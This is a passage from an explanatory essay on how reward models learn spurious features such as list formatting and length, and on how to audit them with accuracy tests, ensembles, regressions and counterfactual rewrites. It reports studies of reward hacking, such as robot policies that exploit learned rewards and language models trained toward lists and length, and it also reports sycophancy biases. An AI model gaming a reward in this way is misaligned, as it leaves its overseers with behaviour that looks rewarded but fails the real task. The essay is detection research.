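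If the model from the list example is trained on unlimited data with p = 0.9 and then tested on data with p = 0.5, its average loss is 0.69, about the same as if it gave every answer the same score. The best weights for the new data would give a loss of 0.53, and the difference of 0.16 is the shift error. The trained model always scores the answer with a list higher, so it picks the correct answer in 90% of pairs when p is 0.9, 50% when p is 0.5 and 10% when p is 0.1. A model that used only its reading of the text would be correct in 85% of pairs in all three cases.

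The harm depends on both the spurious feature's weight and how the data changes. When the core features' average differences stay the same, the objective changes, to first order, by (β/2)θ_s times the change in μ_s. If lists keep accompanying correct answers at the same rate, relying on lists does no harm, and in this example it makes the model slightly more accurate.

The theorem treats the features as fixed, so more data could still help by improving them. A neural network might use additional pairs to learn to recognize correct answers more accurately, which would reduce the list's weight. The weight falls from 1.20 to 0.78 when that accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. Whether more data improves accuracy in this way has to be tested empirically.

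### What the simulations found

Moya and colleagues first tested the formula on linear models with five core and five spurious features. The learned spurious weights matched the prediction when leads were small but exceeded it when leads were larger, as the list's weight does. This happens because the logistic loss flattens at large leads, so the same average difference moves the weights further. Correcting for this flattening restored the match in their experiments, but the correction does not always work. In the list example, it gives the list a weight of about 1.79, while the exact value is 1.20.

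One of the linear tests used simulated annotators who judged only by core features, with which the spurious features were correlated. The spurious weights rose past the predicted level and then drifted downward, but were still above the prediction after 15,000 steps. The paper attributes the gap to leads that had grown too large for the approximation. A slow return to zero could also produce this pattern, since these weights should end up at zero if the model can measure everything the annotators use.

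Another test measured accuracy as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy rose mildly on data like the training data, but levelled off just below 50% on data where the sign of the spurious features was reversed. This fits the argument about shift error, though the cause is not entirely clear. The labels again depended only on core features, so an unrestricted model should eventually have given the spurious features no weight. But the experiment limited the total size of the weights, which can favor spreading weight over correlated features, and the paper does not examine how much this contributed.

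The neural-network test is closer to the situation in the list example. Each response had a hidden quality, and simulated annotators chose between responses by quality alone. The model received ten core features, each equal to the quality plus a lot of noise, ten spurious features that also correlated with quality, and a shortcut feature that followed quality with very little noise. A fixed random network mixed these features together, so the model had to learn how to extract the useful information.

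After ordinary training, the network's accuracy was about 0.7 higher on pairs in which the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs in which they opposed it. When the researchers reversed the correlation, its accuracy was about 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. That accuracy stayed about the same as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, so more data did not teach this network to judge quality well enough to replace the shortcut. But the shortcut was a much more precise measure of quality than any core feature, so the experiment resembles a list with p well above 0.85. A weaker correlation might give a different result.

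### Networks tend to learn easy features first

The derivation assumes that the model can already measure the features. A neural network also has to learn how to compute them, and some are much easier than others. It can detect a bulleted list from a few characters, but it may have to follow a long argument to check an answer.

Learning the easy feature first slows the learning of the hard one because it lowers the factor w in the pairs that the easy feature predicts correctly. In the list example, the average push toward a higher weight on perceived correctness is 0.28 at the start of training. If the network first learns to use the list alone, as well as it can, it predicts the label correctly in 82% of pairs, and w in those pairs falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The average push toward perceived correctness then drops to 0.10, although correctness is as informative as before.

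Linear models eventually recover from this because their loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches in time, but neural networks may not. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) names the effect and argues that it helps explain why networks rely on superficial correlations instead of more abstract, more robust features. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) prove that if a spurious feature has little enough noise relative to its signal, it almost exclusively determines a network's output on most examples. They also show that examples with spurious features can be distinguished by the network's outputs early in training.

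Later learning does not necessarily remove the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learned core features more slowly when the spurious feature was made simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The networks formed separate subnetworks for core and spurious features, and they kept the spurious one even after they had fully learned the core features. A reward model could therefore become good at judging correctness and still score responses higher for containing lists.

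These studies concern classification in general. Most reward models start from a language model that has already learned much about text, so they may have less trouble learning to recognize a correct answer than a network trained from scratch would. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes standard training as often keeping networks from learning complex features. It proposes training a network repeatedly, each time preventing it from using the directions that dominated its earlier weights.

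Preference data can contain simple features that predict which response was chosen. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO data in which one language model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones. For some pairs of models, the difference in length was enough to identify the chosen response. For two other pairs, a simple classifier trained on stylistic features such as bold text, but not length, had AUROCs of 83% and 100%. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one. A network trained on the dataset with the 100% score could predict the labels without learning anything about quality. The study did not change these features during training, so it can't establish that they caused the weak results it found on downstream tasks.

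### How far the theory applies

The formula is accurate only while leads are small, and it applies to log-linear policies with fixed features. Moya and colleagues respond that linear analysis is a standard way to isolate this kind of failure. They also argue that the same pattern appeared in their neural network and in a small language model trained on invented hotel comparisons, although neither met the assumptions. These results support using the theory to predict that a spurious feature will receive weight, but not using the formula to calculate how much weight it has in a commercial reward model.

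The paper's experiments all use synthetic data. The stated reason is that the experiments had to vary the spurious features while keeping the true preferences fixed, which is rarely possible with real preference data because the two are entangled. Broader evaluation on natural preference data is described as an important next step.

Length is likely to be a difficult test because it is not purely spurious. *One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model based on DeBERTa rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and penalize it. Either bias can come from correlations in the preference pairs or from a developer's attempt to remove length bias, so a model's preference for short answers is not enough to identify the cause.

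## Why accuracy and simple correlation tests mislead

In the list example, the table of weights shows that a reward model trained at p = 0.9 adds 1.20 points for a list. Real reward models have billions of parameters and no such table. The simplest tests, called naive detectors here, use accuracy or correlations with labels and scores to infer how much a model relies on a feature, without changing any response. Each test works under conditions that preference data often don't meet.

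### Held-out accuracy

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs held out from training, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls accuracy a natural yardstick and the main focus of current benchmarks, but cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

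Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so lists accompany correct answers at the same rate in both. The table shows how often three models from the list example agree with the labels when that rate is different in the test set.

| Reward model | Points added by a list | Test set with p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores lists | 0 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
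| Trained at p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Trained at p = 0.9 | 1.20 | 82% | 50% | 18% |

A developer who selects models by accuracy at p = 0.9 would choose the one that always favours the list. That would be the right choice if the model only had to score pairs like these.

A test set with a different correlation reveals this model's reliance on lists, but not that of the model trained at p = 0.8. The p = 0.8 model's 0.80 points for a list never outweigh its 1.07 points for perceived correctness, so it makes the same choice as the first model in every test pair. Its reliance matters when two answers look equally correct, because it then always favours the one with the list. If it had also learned to give 0.3 points for another spurious feature, a wrong-looking answer with both features would beat a correct-looking answer with neither.

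Testing on a separate benchmark helps only if the benchmark's labels don't contain the same correlations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has six subsets, built mostly from new human prompts. In most subsets, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding surface cues that predict labels, reports such cues in several of these subsets. Length and formatting were the main cues for rejected responses in the subset that tests for off-topic answers. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. Refusing may well be the right response there, but a model would get the same credit for recognizing only the apology as for recognizing the danger.

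*UNMASK* found no significant cues among 95 candidates in the precise-instructions subset, which includes requests such as answering without a certain letter. The highest-scoring reward model in Malik and colleagues' results reached 98.4% on off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Surface cues may have made the off-topic and safety subsets easier, although precise instructions could also be harder to check.

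### Accurate rewards, failed policies

Simulated robots allow a stricter test, because researchers can write the true reward themselves and check whether a policy trained on the learned reward does the task. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* used this test on three tasks: touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 preference pairs per task by comparing recorded runs under the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

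| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

Weak optimization can't explain these failures, because the learned reward scored the failed policies above the successful ones. In Reacher, it gave an average of 45.0 to the policy that mostly missed the target and 3.4 to the policy that mostly reached it.

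The feeding task shows how this can happen with a test accuracy of nearly 98%. In most recorded runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth meant a better run. The learned reward favoured smaller values even after they became negative, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so this mistake rarely lowered test accuracy. The reward model had learned the wrong relationship to distance from the mouth, a core feature of the task, and removing irrelevant inputs did not help.

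In Reacher, removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot. High joint speeds were slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning it much faster than in any recorded run.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to which learned reward would work better. In tests with noisy preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. When the researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than those learned from clean labels on situations from the training data, but further from it on situations that the policies reached during reinforcement learning. Even a comparison with the true reward can therefore mislead if it uses only situations from the training data.

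Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, followed up with six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. "Offline" means the learner can only ask about runs recorded beforehand. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, though stopping anywhere would also still the water. In the other three, the goal has a misleading configuration in 90% of training environments. For example, most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow.

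Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. They attribute such differences mainly to how often a seed learned the spurious goal. Their method, which chooses the most informative runs to ask about and sorts them into a single ranking, raised the average to 17.65 and cut the standard deviation to 1.97. It also had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

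These environments are much simpler than language, so the failure rates are weak evidence about commercial reward models. But the failures show that a learned reward can be highly accurate on held-out pairs and still train the wrong behaviour.

### Agreement within an ensemble

If training runs can end up with different goals, developers could train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with T5, a family of language models. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five copies with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models.

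The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models disagreed even more when reinforcement learning moved the responses away from the training data.

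Averaging the scores of several reward models helped with errors of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest models to choose among sampled summaries and compared the choices with ordinary outputs. The choices of single models had a win rate of 85.3%, and those made by averaging five models with different pretraining had a win rate of 90%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a language model not trained on those preferences also preferred the ensembles' choices.

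Most or all of the models shared some errors. In a dialogue dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. Reinforcement learning raised the share to about 50% with three of the five individual reward models and with their average. Counting lists in the labelled data would not have predicted this increase. In the summarization task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the outputs, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

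The list example has this problem even without extrapolation. If five developers each train a model on their own 1,000 pairs with p = 0.9, the five list weights will mostly lie between 1.0 and 1.4, so all five models will add points for lists.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives a response the score

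score = quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error that all judges share and uⱼ is the judge's own error. Both vary from response to response. With J judges whose own errors are independent and equally variable,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error does not affect disagreement because it moves every score by the same amount. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, but adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5.

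No statistic computed only from the judges' scores can reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds one point for a list, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges were unbiased and lists really made responses one point better. Only outside evidence about quality, or additional assumptions, can distinguish the two cases.

In experiments with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. In another test, five judges chose among up to 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With all 32, the average of all five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the benefit may differ in size for stronger models.

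Disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong. *Judging the Judges* warns that discarding responses on which judges disagree may remove cases where a single judge correctly noticed a safety problem. An ensemble therefore helps reduce errors that differ between models, but agreement among its models is not evidence that they ignore a spurious feature.

### Correlation between a feature and the score

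A more direct test is to compare the scores of responses with and without the feature. In the list example, an auditor can count how often the answer with the list gets the higher score, or calculate its average lead. That average lead combines the model's reliance with whatever the list indicates about the rest of the answer:

average lead = weight on the list + r × weight on perceived correctness.

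As before, r is the average product of the two differences, now calculated on the audit set. It is 0.56 at p = 0.9, zero at p = 0.5 and −0.42 at p = 0.2.

| Reward model | Points added by a list | Audit set | Listed answer scores higher | Average lead of listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores lists | 0 | p = 0.9 | 78% | +0.71 |
| Trained at p = 0.7 | 0.50 | p = 0.2 | 29% | 0.00 |
| Trained at p = 0.8 | 0.80 | p = 0.2 | 29% | +0.34 |
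| Trained at p = 0.8 | 0.80 | p = 0.5 | 50% | +0.80 |

The first row is a false alarm. Lists don't affect the model's scores, but it scores the answer with a list higher in 78% of pairs because that answer usually reads as correct. In the next two rows, lists mostly accompany wrong answers. Both models add points for a list, yet counting which answer scores higher suggests that they penalise lists. The average lead is a somewhat better measure, but it fails to detect one model's reliance on lists and understates the other's by more than half.

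The last row has the audit set this test needs, with lists equally common among correct and wrong answers, so the average lead equals the points added by a list. The count still doesn't reveal the reliance, because perceived correctness decides every pair. An auditor using this test should therefore compare average scores, after first checking that the feature is unrelated to quality in the audit set, which requires knowing the quality of the responses.

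Knowing the direction of the error in a correlation can help us interpret it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) plots length against reward for ten reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The correlation was between 0.18 and 0.41 for nine of them and slightly negative for the tenth. The shorter response is correct in about 60% of RewardBench pairs, so quality is unlikely to explain the positive correlations. If anything, they may understate how much the models rely on length.

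However, these correlations could also come from differences between prompts, because they pool responses to different prompts and preference pairs don't determine how scores compare between prompts. A model that gives higher scores to all responses on topics that need long answers would show a positive correlation between length and score, even if it didn't favour the longer response to any single prompt. Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this.

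### Controlling for quality

An auditor who can measure quality could compare responses of equal quality, or include quality in a regression alongside the feature. In the list example, this works perfectly if the auditor knows which answers are correct. A model that ignores lists favours the correct answer in 85% of pairs whether or not that answer has the list, so the model's apparent reliance on lists is zero.

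The comparison quickly becomes unreliable when the measure of quality has errors. Suppose a grader identifies the correct answer in 90% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to lists. In 100 pairs with p = 0.9, the grader will call the answer without the list correct 18 times and will be wrong in nine of them. The model that ignores lists therefore agrees with the grader in only half of those 18 pairs, compared with 84% of the 82 pairs where the grader calls the listed answer correct. The grader's errors cause this gap, but the auditor would conclude that the model has trouble recognizing a correct answer without a list.

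Regression has the same problem. Let a be the share of pairs the grader gets right, λ = 2p − 1 and m = 2a − 1. The model that ignores lists gives the truly correct answer an average lead of 0.89 points. A regression of its score differences on the list and the grader's verdict then assigns the list

0.89 × λ(1 − m²) / (1 − λ²m²) points.

| Accuracy of the grader, at p = 0.9 | Points wrongly attributed to a list |
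|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.59 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.71 |

A grader with 90% accuracy removes only about 40% of the false alarm. Collecting more pairs would not remove the remaining 0.43 points, because they come from the grader's errors rather than from chance. The regression in the sycophancy study may have the same problem, since it used GPT-4 to judge which response was more truthful. If GPT-4 made mistakes, and agreeable responses were more often truthful, the regression may have attributed some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement.

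A grader who likes lists causes the opposite error. The quality ratings already include a bonus for lists, so controlling for those ratings hides some of the reward model's reliance on lists. This is a particular risk when the grader is another language model trained on similar preferences.

Some methods avoid measuring quality by assuming that it doesn't depend on the feature. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve that predicts a response's reward from its length, then subtract the prediction. The correlation between reward and length falls nearly to zero for most models, but the method also removes any correlation that arises because quality varies with length.

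Applied to lists at p = 0.9, this correction would subtract 0.71 points per list from the model that ignores lists, so that model would start penalizing them. The model trained at p = 0.9 would go from adding 1.20 points for a list to subtracting nearly half a point. Both corrected models would pass a test based on the correlation between lists and scores, because that correlation would be exactly zero.

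Huang and colleagues recognize that their assumption can fail. Because shorter answers are more often right in RewardBench, they argue that the ideal correlation there is slightly negative. They add a constant that controls how much of the predicted reward to subtract. Average accuracy rose most, by 3.14 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the prediction, compared with 2.93 points when they subtracted the prediction itself. Choosing this constant well requires knowing how length and quality are related, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The gain in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model can score higher on RewardBench by favouring short answers. In RewardBench's hardest chat subset, a rule that always picks the shorter response would be right 90% of the time.

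A second measure of quality can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They remove the noise by calculating each judge's errors against both measures and using the covariance between the two sets of errors. In the list example, if two graders are each right 90% of the time, a similar correction reduces the false 0.43 points to zero by replacing the variance of one grader's verdicts with the covariance between the two graders' verdicts.

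Two measures of quality plausibly have independent errors when one is a program that checks the answer and the other is a language model. Independence is harder to defend when both are language models, and the two may not even agree on which responses are good. Afrin and Shihab compared quality scores from two reward models of different families. The scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer.

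## Testing one feature with counterfactual pairs

To test how list formatting affects a reward model's score, an auditor can take one answer, make a copy that presents the same content as a list, and have the model score both. The content is the same, so any difference in score comes from the list, and the auditor doesn't have to measure how good the answer is.

In the list example, the model trained at p = 0.9 scores the copy with a list 1.20 points higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a 77% probability of being preferred. A model that ignores lists gives the two copies equal scores, so the probability is 50%. These results are the same whether lists accompany 90% or 10% of the correct answers in the audit set. The test also detects the preference for lists in the model trained at p = 0.8. That model adds 0.80 points for a list, but it chose the same answers as the model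 that ignores lists in every accuracy test.

Averaging the score differences is more informative than counting how often the copy with the list wins, because every model in the example that rewards lists at all would score that copy higher in 100% of pairs, whether a list adds 0.50 points or 1.20.

Formatting is one of the easier features to change without changing anything else. *SteerRM* (2026), which presents a method for reducing format bias, subtracts the score of a plain-text response from the score of a Markdown version with the same content. For most other features, researchers ask a language model to write the second version, and the model may change other things too.

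*Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a simple version of this test for the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with "AI" and one without. One reward model scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four other reward models more often scored the response without it higher. Yet when those four ranked sampled responses to choose the best, the responses with "AI" scored higher on average. A model that doesn't rely on a feature can still select for it if the feature accompanies something the model rewards.

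### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites, so that the rewriter's unintended changes cancel out. In one example, they asked GPT-4o to make a typo-filled film review start with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The result had no typos either, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, which is much more plausible for the first letter of a review.

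RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Let R be the reward model's score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of response y with and without the feature. The estimated effect for one response is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y originally has the feature,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

Neither line uses the original response's score. Averaging the first line over all responses that had the feature estimates how much the feature contributes to their scores (the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT). Averaging the second over the responses that lacked it estimates how much the feature would add to theirs (the average treatment effect on the untreated, or ATU). The average over all responses is the average treatment effect (ATE). The ATT and ATU can differ, for example if a model rewards lists in instructions but not in condolence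 letters, and most lists are in instructions.

The second rewrite can make a large difference. In one published example, GPT-4o lengthened a casually typed answer about first-person shooter games, and its score from the reward model ArmoRM rose by 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened the answer again, the score fell by only 0.007. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the extra length, possibly the tidier writing.

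Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several of the top reward models on RewardBench. Simply comparing responses with and without a feature gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with a version from NCSOFT that was meant to correct several biases, including length. According to RATE's estimates, the correction reduced length bias less than it had appeared to and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

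These estimates apply to the extra length GPT-4o adds when told to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else". A person who writes a longer answer usually includes more information, and a model could respond to that quite differently. The evidence for the method itself is better, since its estimates stayed close to a known effect of zero when the researchers planted misleading correlations in the test data.

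### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average under two main conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the feature, and the effect of those changes on the score must add to the feature's own effect without interacting with it.

The table shows what happens when the first condition fails. It uses an invented rewriter and the model from the list example that adds 1.20 points for a list.

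| What else the rewriter does | One rewrite, adding a list | One rewrite, removing a list | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Polishes every text, worth 0.60 points | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Also adds detail worth 0.30 points to every list it writes, and cuts that detail when it removes the list | 2.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Rewriting twice removes the effect of the polish but not of the extra detail, which appears only in the versions with lists. If half of the original responses had lists, averaging the estimates from the two kinds of single rewrite would give 1.35, which is closer to the true effect than RATE's 1.50. The second rewrite therefore helps correct for changes the rewriter always makes, but it can increase the error when those changes depend on whether a list is being added or removed.

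For example, the second condition fails if the model rewards lists only in well-written text. RATE would then measure the effect of lists in GPT-4o's polished prose, which could be larger than their effect in the original responses.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a different correction for some features, including verbosity. It subtracts the change caused by a matched control rewrite from the change caused by the rewrite of interest. This should also remove the effects of the rewriter's general habits, but the effect of detail the rewriter adds only when making a list would probably remain.

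Unintended changes matter most when the feature being tested has a small effect. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language model judges, derives an error bound that grows with the size of the unintended changes relative to the intended one. An error of 0.30 points hardly matters for a feature that changes the score by 3 points, but it could account for the entire apparent effect of a feature that has no effect on the score.

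### Five features and a human comparison

A reward model that relies on a feature is not necessarily wrong, because people may have the same preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had people and models judge the same counterfactual pairs. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrite that version to have less of it. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites.

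The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language-processing research. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as additional judges.

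The study reports two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which a judge favors the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. The researchers first removed pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 85 to 98 pairs per feature.

| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration of reward models | Votes against the human majority |
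|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at least 26% | 28% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 23% |
| Sycophancy | lower than people's | about 50% | about 41% | 26% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 14% |

The last column is derived from the agreement rates in the paper. It gives a rough benchmark for miscalibration, since even people often disagreed with the majority. The reward models agreed with the majority slightly more often than individual annotators did on structure, but disagreed with it far more often on jargon and vagueness.

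The jargon results show why the human comparison matters. A skew of 47.5% is close to what a model that ignores jargon would produce, so the reward models did not generally favor it. People, however, rejected the version with jargon in about four out of five pairs. The models' main fault was failing to penalize something readers disliked, rather than rewarding a spurious feature.

Miscalibration also needs careful interpretation because it depends heavily on the two skews. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed in 49% of the jargon pairs and 19% of the structure pairs, which is close to the observed figures. The models' choices on jargon are therefore a poor guide to how people would judge a particular pair. The low miscalibration for structure mostly reflects a strong preference that both share, and is weaker evidence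 that they agree about when a list is useful.

The structure result is also uncertain because the paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where the one for removing structure should be. This may be only a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the two versions may not have differed in structure as intended.

### Comparing the pairs with the training data

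In the training sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs that differed in structure. The reward models seem to amplify this imbalance, with a skew of 89.5%.

A model can have a much higher skew than its training data without amplifying the bias in that data. In the list example with p = 0.7, the answer with the list wins 66% of training pairs. The best-fitting model adds 0.50 points for a list, and its predicted probabilities match the training preferences exactly. It still scores the copy with the list higher in every counterfactual pair, for a skew of 100%. The list wins only 66% of training pairs because those pairs also differ in correctness and have noisy labels. The copies in a counterfactual pair differ only in the list, so the 0.50 points always determine which one scores higher.

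The paper's main correlations, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, both come from the counterfactual pairs. They show that people and the model reacted differently to the same edits, but they, too, fail to show that the model amplified a pattern in its training data.

The reward models' preference for longer responses does not seem to be a simple amplification of a correlation in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between length and human choices, about the same in the training sample as in the counterfactual pairs. Annotators had not favored longer responses overall, yet the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. The models could have learned to reward length through the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, if longer responses were worse in other ways but lost less often than those faults would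 predict. The preference could also come from the language models that the reward models were built on. To find out, researchers would have to change the correlation in the training data and train new models.

### Newer models have different biases

The reward models in that study date from 2024, and the other judges from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer models suggest that some biases have weakened or reversed.

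*One Bias After Another* reports a reversal in which some reward models overcorrected for length. It tested five models, including three from Skywork's second generation. When the researchers lengthened correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477, several of the newer models became less likely to pick them over wrong ones. The earlier Skywork models had favoured longer answers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but the two studies used different questions, so their results can't be compared directly.

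*One Bias After Another* tested for a bias against uncertainty without using a rewriter, by putting a fixed phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", before the answer. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred wrong answers without the phrase to the same answers with it, although hedging is more appropriate when the answer is wrong.

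The sycophancy test changed the user's message instead of the response. It used questions for which a reward model had given the correct answer the highest score, and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The candidate answers stayed the same, so rewording can't explain the switches.

More recent language models are less sensitive to answer order when they act as judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early GPT-4o with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts, but at most 6% for any of the newer ones. Because a verdict can also change by chance, they had subtracted the share that changed when a judge saw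 the same pair again in the same order.

All five newer judges penalized padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Lukassen and colleagues detected the penalty only because they padded the better answer in some pairs. The benchmark they started from pads only the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalizes padding look robust or even more accurate. Emotional tone affected the newer judges at least as much as the older ones.

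The study did not include reward models, but it did examine models that return a probability for each answer. An edit often moved that probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. If a developer used the probability as a reward, training could exploit a preference that counting verdicts would miss.

### When an edit changes the substance

Some features can't be changed without changing what a response claims. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made an answer more negative by changing a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE would attribute the 0.070-point difference between the two rewrites to positive sentiment, although the reward model may have given the negative version a lower score because it was false.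 Rewriting twice can't correct this, because the false statement appears only in the negative version.

Vagueness has a similar problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the less vague version by explaining the most relevant aspect in more depth, so readers may prefer that version for the additional information. The result still shows that the reward models undervalued specific answers, but vagueness in this sense is closer to a core feature than a spurious one.

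A feature may also have no clear meaning for a particular response. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it rewrote the question to ask whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square". The effect of that phrase on a reward model's score is weak evidence of how the model treats sentiment in ordinary writing.

Automated checks can't fully settle whether an edit has changed too much. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites in an emotional tone changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. This may be because some questions were difficult, or because some rewrites changed the answers' clarity as well as their tone. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same pairs could distinguish these explanations.

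Those judgments are expensive, and the samples are small. With 89 usable pairs for length, the human skew of 33.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The agreement rate implies that all three annotators agreed on only 14 of those pairs, or 16%. Three people choosing at random between two responses would agree 25% of the time, though the annotators could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. On vagueness, all three annotators agreed on 57% of pairs, but they were the paper's authors and knew what the study was testing.

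## Finding features that nobody listed in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues could test length, structure and jargon because researchers already suspected them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first searched for recurring differences between responses, then checked which of them predicted the label. In Community Alignment, they found that emphasizing environmental sustainability, which few auditors would think to test, lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points after adjusting for length.

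Several methods now produce candidate features that nobody listed in advance. An auditor still needs a counterfactual test to find out whether a reward model relies on those features.

### From response differences to named features

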